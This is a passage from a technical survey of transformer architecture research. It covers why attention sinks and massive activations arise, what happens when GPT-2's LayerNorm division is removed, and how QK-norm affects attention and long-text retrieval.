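Barbero and colleagues found the opposite trend when all positions counted. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. Sun and colleagues' much larger models already had many sinks after training on texts of 256 tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks accumulate during training until they level off, so the larger models may have reached that level.

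### Why heads would need a sink

The simplest explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head, so the head stays inactive by attending to a sink, which has a small value vector.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, which has the smallest value vector.

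If sinks serve this purpose, giving heads another way to switch off should make sinks unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this with gates that multiply a head's output by a number calculated from the current token's vector. With one such gate for each head, only 6.4% of heads had sinks and the largest activation fell to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Gates that did not depend on the input left sinks in 41.3% of heads. A gate that depended only on position also had almost no effect, so a gate seems to replace the sink only if it can respond to the current context.

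OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS uses a different substitute. Each head has a learned score $b$ that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

If $b$ is 3 and ten tokens each score 0, the tokens together get only 33% of the weight, and the rest goes to no token. Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks or massive activations on this model's real tokens.

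Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks exist to limit how much tokens mix. Attention averages information from different tokens, and after many layers this can make their vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged, which slows the mixing. Larger models have more layers and more heads, which would explain why they have more sinks. The three Llama models fit this explanation, but they also differ in many other ways.

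Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the effect spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the beginning of the text, which also removed the sink. However, removing the marker may have disrupted the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, which had always seen a marker at the start during training, removing it cut the share of heads with sinks from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink.

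The success of gates is consistent with both explanations, because a gate that switches off an unneeded head also prevents mixing. Neither explanation predicts the strong effect of head size, which seems to depend on whether a head can distinguish the sink from other tokens rather than on why it would need a sink.

### Large values as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues argue that the massive activations become so large because large values are useful for rescaling the other dimensions. A large entry increases the divisor that normalisation applies to every dimension, which makes the others smaller.

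Their main evidence concerns what they call residual sinks, which are dimensions with large values in nearly all tokens. Massive activations, by contrast, occur in only a few tokens. In one model, dimension 304 was a residual sink, and its learned scale fell as low as 0.004, while the scale in most dimensions was close to 1. The large value increases the divisor, but the small scale then reduces the value itself to almost nothing. This is what one would expect if the purpose of the large value were to shrink the other entries. But the query, key and value weights for that dimension could be large enough to make up for the small scale, so the product of the scale and those weights would be better evidence.

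Qiu and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on the values in the residual stream. Training failed with a cap of 100, while a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. When they added gates to the attention heads, training succeeded even with a cap of 10. In another experiment, they gave RMSNorm a learned multiplier before the division, so that an ordinary value in the residual stream could become large inside the normalisation layer. This moved some of the large values into the model's parameters, and the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640. The loss also improved slightly.

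Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh model had a loss of 2.216, far worse than the ordinary model's 1.964, while Sun and colleagues' DynamicTanh model did as well as their baseline. These results seem to contradict each other, but the learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues could train the DynamicTanh model only at a rate of 0.0005, and compared it with an ordinary model trained at 0.0043. Sun and colleagues' baseline rate was only 0.0003. Normalisation may therefore matter mostly because it permits faster training.

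### Large values as protection from large gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the cause in training itself. During training, gradients flow backwards through the model and determine how its weights change. Attention weights carry these gradients back to the tokens that supplied the information. If $g_i$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $i$, the gradient for the value vector at position $j$ is

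$$\nabla_{v_j}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\ge j}a_{ij}\,g_i$$

A sink receives attention from many later positions, so it collects gradients from all of them. Chen and colleagues measured the gradients at the normalised input to attention in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

A large divisor weakens this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. When a vector's root mean square is 60, a small change to the vector changes the normalised output about a sixtieth as much as it would at a root mean square of 1. The gradient shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through the normalisation layer. On this account, massive activations develop because they protect the rest of the model from the sink's large gradients.

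To test this, Chen and colleagues reduced the gradients in another way. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by

$$\frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2+C}$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. When $|v|^2$ is much larger than $C$, almost nothing changes. When it is a ninth of $C$, the vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, and so does its gradient in every direction but one. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so the method affects them most.

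In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale cut the median ratio of the first token's gradient to its neighbours' from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive activations shrank considerably, but the attention sinks remained. The same happened in a model with 1 billion parameters.

V-scale also changes the values, which could have caused the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model that used the ordinary values in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and it kept many of its sinks. This is the best evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations. It doesn't rule out other causes, and because the altered gradients were not the true gradients of the loss, they may have changed what the model learned in other ways.

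The gradient-only experiment is also evidence that rescaling doesn't fully explain massive activations, because it left the model's forward calculations unchanged. The experiments with capped values can't separate the two explanations. A cap prevents large values from both rescaling other dimensions and weakening gradients, and losing either effect could make training fail. Gates could then allow training to succeed by removing the need for sinks, which would also remove the large gradients.

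Sun and colleagues' experiment on text length could provide a harder test of the gradient account. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted towards the loss, the largest activation rose to 38,470, although just 13.0% of heads had sinks. If sinks cause massive activations, the activations should have become smaller. But the model's gradients all came from predictions at later positions, where nobody measured the sinks. The result would fit the gradient account if the heads attended strongly to the first token at those positions. Otherwise, something other than sinks must have made the activations so large.

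## What happens to attention when the normalisation is removed or moved?

Researchers have removed LayerNorm's division from every size of GPT-2, and the models still predict text almost as well. Without the division, the first token's vector stays at an ordinary size, but 45% of heads still use that token as an attention sink. Many recent models add another division after the query and key projections. This makes training more stable, but models with it give less attention to the relevant passage of a text.

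### Taking the division out of GPT-2

Freezing a divisor for analysis leaves the model unchanged. Removing the division is a stronger test because the model then has to work without it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this with the smallest GPT-2. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues) extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The full paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describes the procedure.

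The method replaces each token's own divisor with a constant $\bar{\sigma}$, the average divisor over all tokens in a training batch. The mean subtraction, the scale and the bias all stay. In the notation used for the divisors earlier, the part of the score that shapes the pattern becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\left[\frac{(\tilde{W}_Q y_i)\cdot(\tilde{W}_K y_j)}{\bar{\sigma}^2} + \frac{c_Q\cdot(\tilde{W}_K y_j)}{\bar{\sigma}}\right]$$

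Both terms survive, but content that a head doesn't read can no longer change the token's score in that head.

Replacing every divisor at once damages the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model on web text after each step. They started with the normalisation layers in front of the feed-forward blocks, then replaced those in front of the attention blocks, and finally the one at the end of the stack.

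In GPT-2, the queries, keys and values of a block share one normalisation layer. The researchers split it into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, which made the fine-tuning more stable. Of the two, only the query-key copy directly affects the attention patterns in its layer, and it was fairly easy to remove. Removing it caused only small jumps in the loss, and in some trial runs the researchers could remove it from all layers at once. They always had to remove the value copies one at a time, and training failed most often during this step.

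So the division may matter less for which tokens heads attend to than for the information they pass on. But this is uncertain, because the model had already adapted to constant divisors elsewhere before the team removed the division from the attention blocks.

Training also pushed the model towards vectors of equal size. The researchers added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\cdot\text{mean}\big[(\sigma-\hat{\sigma})^2\big]$$

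where $\sigma$ is a token's standard deviation at the end of the stack and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the average for ordinary tokens. The average leaves out the first token and end-of-text markers, but the penalty applies to them too. An earlier version without the penalty worked for the smallest GPT-2 but not for the larger ones.

### How much prediction suffers

Fine-tuning changes a model even if its LayerNorm stays in place, so the researchers also trained a control for each size. The controls kept LayerNorm and were trained without the penalty for the same number of steps (300 for the smallest model and 800 for the largest). The first three columns of figures give the loss on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning. The last column gives the loss on the Pile, a more varied collection, without the texts that contain tokens never found in OpenWebText.

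| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | Division removed | Gap to control | Gap on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 0.0671 | 0.0645 |
| Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 0.0252 | 0.0628 |
| Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 0.0144 | 0.0085 |
| XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 0.0253 | 0.0171 |

Removing normalisation makes GPT-2 perform slightly worse than the control, with about 2.6% higher perplexity for GPT-2 XL. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so the division seems to provide a small, lasting benefit. Every altered model still beats the original on OpenWebText, so without the control, removal would seem to improve GPT-2.

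On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without the division had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few texts caused nearly all of the difference. These texts contained tokens, such as control characters, that the model had not seen during fine-tuning. An unfamiliar token may have produced a very large vector, which LayerNorm would have scaled to a normal size but dividing by a constant left too large.

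### The first token at an ordinary size

In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, attention in layer 3 lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. In the model without LayerNorm's division, the vector's length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The penalty on uneven sizes encourages this, but the same change appeared in experiments without it.

Suppose LayerNorm shrinks the first token's long vector to the usual size, and the token's key then scores 2.4 with a typical query in one attention head. With a constant divisor suited to ordinary tokens, the same vector would be about seven times too long and its key would score about 17. Almost every query in that head would then attend only to the first token. To prevent this, fine-tuning must shorten the vector or weaken the weights applied to it.

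The sinks shrank much less than the vector. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the share of heads with a sink, by the usual 30% threshold, fell from 55.3% in the original model (95% confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% without the division (42.0% to 48.5%). The intervals don't overlap, but the paper gives no figure for the control, so fine-tuning alone may account for some of the drop.

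Sinks can survive without normalisation because a head only needs to distinguish the first token from the others, and the direction of its vector can be enough. The first token attends only to itself and always has the same position embedding, so its vector can keep a distinctive direction whatever the vector's length. GPT-2 also keeps its query biases, which can raise the score of a key with that direction for every query. The DynamicTanh model that Sun and colleagues trained also had sinks, even though it did not divide each vector by a measure of its size.

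Removing normalisation should have a stronger effect in the first layer, because Kamoda and colleagues trace the sink there to the first token's large divisor. If they are right, first-layer sinks should disappear unless fine-tuning creates them in another way. The published sink rate combines all layers, so it can't confirm this, but the models are public, so anyone could count the sinks in each layer.

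### Errors that LayerNorm did not cause

The altered models also let researchers check how much error a frozen divisor introduces. In the smallest GPT-2, the researchers estimated each head's direct effect on the output with the last normalisation layer's divisor frozen, then compared the estimate with the effect of deleting the head's contribution. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control. In the model without the division, the error was zero because the two calculations are identical.

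Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching any more accurate. Ordinary patching is slow when there are thousands of vectors to test, so attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate how each patch would change the output. Interpretability researchers had suspected that LayerNorm made these estimates inaccurate, because its derivative is zero when a vector changes only in length.

The researchers tested this on 480 prompts whose answer is one of two names, patching the residual stream before each block of the smallest GPT-2 model. The average improvement over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates were about as inaccurate as before.

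LayerNorm's division can't have been the main source of error in this test. The softmax could be another source. If two tokens each have half of a head's attention and patching raises one token's score by 4, the derivative predicts that its weight will rise by 1, to an impossible 1.5. The weight actually rises to 0.98. A constant divisor makes attention scores easier to split into parts, but the softmax that turns them into patterns is still just as nonlinear. The test covered only one task, so LayerNorm could still matter more in others.

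Removing the division did disable one mechanism that depends on it. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block affect the model's confidence without favouring any particular next token. They do this by changing the size of the residual vector, and so the last divisor. Disabling the three most important of these neurons raised the original GPT-2 Medium's loss but made no difference in the model without the division. That model was also overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and lower entropy means a model is more certain.

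### What removal can't show

The altered models may have learned a substitute for the division. If all vectors have the same length, dividing each by a constant gives the same result as dividing each by its own length, and the penalty trains the model towards equal lengths. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 can work without the division once it has learned to keep its vectors similar in length, but not that the division had little effect on attention in the original model.

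A direct comparison would run the same text through the original model, the control and the altered model, and measure how much each head's attention pattern changed. The sink rate is too coarse for this because a head that gives the first token 60% of its attention in both the original and altered models counts as unchanged, even if the other 40% has moved to different tokens.

The altered models also began with weights that GPT-2 had learned with LayerNorm, which is a different problem from training without normalisation from scratch. According to the paper, researchers have trained toy language models this way, but state-of-the-art models still use normalisation in training. Removing normalisation could affect sinks differently in Llama, which has no query biases to help preserve them.

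### Normalising queries and keys

Other designs move the division instead of removing it, like the QKV-Norm that Menary and colleagues tested on addition. QK-norm is far more common, and usually works alongside a normalisation layer at the input of the block. It changes the score as follows:

$$\hat{q}_i = \gamma_Q\odot\frac{q_i}{\text{RMS}(q_i)}, \qquad \hat{k}_j = \gamma_K\odot\frac{k_j}{\text{RMS}(k_j)}, \qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\hat{q}_i\cdot\hat{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

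Here $\gamma_Q$ and $\gamma_K$ are learned scales, the same for every token.

*Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) credits Dehghani and colleagues (2023) with observing the problem that QK-norm addresses, in which very large scores gave nearly all the attention to one token and training failed. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced this in small models by raising the learning rate. The queries and keys had become longer but not better aligned. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters could train at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the peak rate that Tao and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter models.

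Long queries and long keys encourage each other. If $\theta$ is the angle between a query and a key, then

$$\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial |q_i|} = \frac{|k_j|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

so the longer the key, the more a small increase in the query's length changes the score. The same holds with the roles reversed. Govindarajan and colleagues describe how a useful token's key grows during training, which makes the related queries grow too, until attention may collapse onto a few tokens.

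QK-norm sets a limit on the scores. If all the learned scales are 1, each normalised query and key has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Their dot product is then at most $d_{\text{head}}$, and the score lies between $-\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. For a head of 128 dimensions the limit is about 11.3. With learned scales, it becomes

$$|s_{ij}| \le \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\max|\gamma_Q|\;\max|\gamma_K|$$

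If the largest entry in each scale is 3, the limit rises to about 102.

The learned scales can therefore bring back some of the growth. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score in a language model with QK-norm rose slowly and then levelled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for tables of data, says that the scales and a further learned multiplier kept growing. The model's developers removed the scales.

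Some alternatives limit the scores more directly. According to *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), soft-capping acts on the scores themselves, while QK-clip reduces the query and key weights whenever the scores exceed a threshold.

### One head or all heads together

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, note that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalise the queries of all heads in a layer as one vector, and do the same with the keys. Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Marin 32B normalise them separately for each head. The smaller model in *IMU-1* (2026) also uses QK-norm, with a single learned multiplier in place of separate query and key scales.

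The limit above holds only when each head is normalised separately. If 32 heads of 128 dimensions are normalised together, only their combined length is fixed, and a single head could in principle have almost all of it. That head's scores could then reach 362, which is 32 times the limit for a separately normalised head.

Shared normalisation, which normalises all heads together, also lets a token have a long key in one head and a short key in another. In the key-length experiment described earlier, Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between texts and found almost no effect on a model with shared QK-norm, but that swap changed only the total length across heads. When they swapped lengths separately in each head, the loss rose by 0.628, compared with 0.769 in the standard model. So a model with shared QK-norm can still use differences in key length between heads.

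In a model without biases, both versions of QK-norm make the attention scores independent of the size of the residual vectors. This helps explain why Olmo models can do without a normalisation layer at the input of attention. When Bertsch and colleagues normalised only the outputs of blocks, without QK-norm, every run failed before the end of training.

### Finding a passage in a long text

QK-norm does little harm on short texts but can hurt retrieval from long ones. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens, one with QK-norm and one without, then fine-tuned both on texts of up to 65,536 tokens. The model with QK-norm scored 48.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the other scored 48.6. On finding a sentence hidden in a text of 65,536 tokens, the model with QK-norm scored 7.93 and the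 other 9.82. The team then left QK-norm out of their new architecture.

Bertsch and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Two groups of three models isolate the effect of normalisation. The figures are scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at 32,000 tokens:

| Base design | Block input normalised, no QK-norm | Block input normalised, QK-norm | Block output normalised, QK-norm |
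|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

QK-norm lowered the Olmo design's long-text score by 7.4 points but the Llama design's by only 1.0. Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the differences to QK-norm, which is clearly right for the Olmo design. In the Llama design, moving the normalisation to the block's output lowered the score more, by 2.9 points. Repeating a run with different starting weights typically changed long-text scores by about 8% of the range between the best and worst models, or about 2 points here, so the Llama design's 1.0-point drop could be chance.

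Another difference between the two designs could explain the gap. In the Olmo design, three out of four layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so only the remaining quarter can attend to anything further back. Any loss of precision in that quarter would be especially harmful. The worst of the 26 models, with a score of 29.9, combined layers with a limited attention window, keys shared between heads, and QK-norm on each head.

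QK-norm plausibly causes the harm by limiting attention scores. Suppose a 128-dimensional head uses QK-norm with scales of 1, and its query has a cosine of 0.6 with the right key and 0 with all the others. The right key then scores 6.8 and the others 0, so the right key gets 47% of the attention among 1,000 keys but only 2.7% among 32,000. Without QK-norm, a query vector three times as long would raise the score to 20.4 and the weight to almost 100% in both cases. With QK-norm, the head could learn larger scales, but these would sharpen its attention for every query, including those with no relevant key.

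### Does QK-norm flatten attention?

The two studies disagree on this. Yang and colleagues argue that QK-norm makes attention flatter. They found that, with QK-norm, the tokens at the end of a text gave less attention to its first ten tokens and to the hidden sentence, and more to irrelevant text.

Bertsch and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly. On 100 long documents, models with QK-norm had lower entropy, so their attention was sharper. Bertsch and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues for the opposite finding but don't explain the difference.

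The measurements may be compatible. Yang and colleagues measured the total attention to all irrelevant text, which would be the same whether a head spread it over thousands of tokens or gave it to a few wrong ones. The results for sinks support the second possibility. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 1.0 nats, compared with 6.9 for a head that spreads all its attention evenly. Weaker sinks should therefore raise entropy, but Bertsch and colleagues found weaker sinks together with lower entropy. This suggests that heads with QK-norm concentrate the rest of their attention on fewer tokens. The models also differed in training and in the version of QK-norm, so this explanation needs a direct test.

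How much QK-norm weakens sinks is uncertain too. Sun and colleagues found only a small difference. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Tao and colleagues trained, the first token's average share of attention depended on the length of the text:

| Length of text (tokens) | Standard attention | QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 512 | 3.9% | 4.2% |

These models had trained on only 20 billion tokens, and the texts were short. Yang and colleagues looked at texts of at least 8,000 tokens and counted the first ten tokens, while Bertsch and colleagues counted the first hundred.

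Across the 26 models, those with stronger sinks tended to have better long-text scores ($R^2 = 0.38$). QK-norm lowers both, so it could produce this correlation by itself even if sinks don't help. A better test would compare models that all have QK-norm or all lack it.

All three studies that measured attention to relevant passages found less of it with QK-norm. Tao and colleagues hid evidence in texts of up to 600 tokens. The ratio of attention on the evidence to attention on the surrounding text was 0.238 with QK-norm and 0.272 without it. But Bertsch and colleagues found at most a slight correlation between attention to the hidden passage and long-text scores, so lower attention may not be why models with QK-norm do worse.

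### Keeping size without letting it grow

Tao and colleagues designed QK-MAP to limit attention scores without discarding information about a vector's size. It computes several learned projections of the attention block's input, takes the sine and cosine of each, and builds the queries and keys from the results. Since $\sin^2 z + \cos^2 z = 1$, these features always have the same total length, but their individual values change when the input grows. At 7 billion parameters, QK-MAP had a validation loss of 2.86, compared with 2.89 for standard attention and 2.90 for QK-norm. It also had the highest ratio of attention to hidden evidence, at 0.338.

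The information about size probably doesn't explain these gains. In the models compared, an RMSNorm layer divides each token's vector by its root mean square before QK-MAP receives it. The only remaining differences in length come from the learned scale, which stretches some directions more than others, so QK-MAP can't recover how large the vector was in the residual stream. QK-MAP also makes queries and keys nonlinear functions of the input, which could improve predictions by itself. Training QK-MAP on input vectors of exactly equal length would distinguish between the two explanations.
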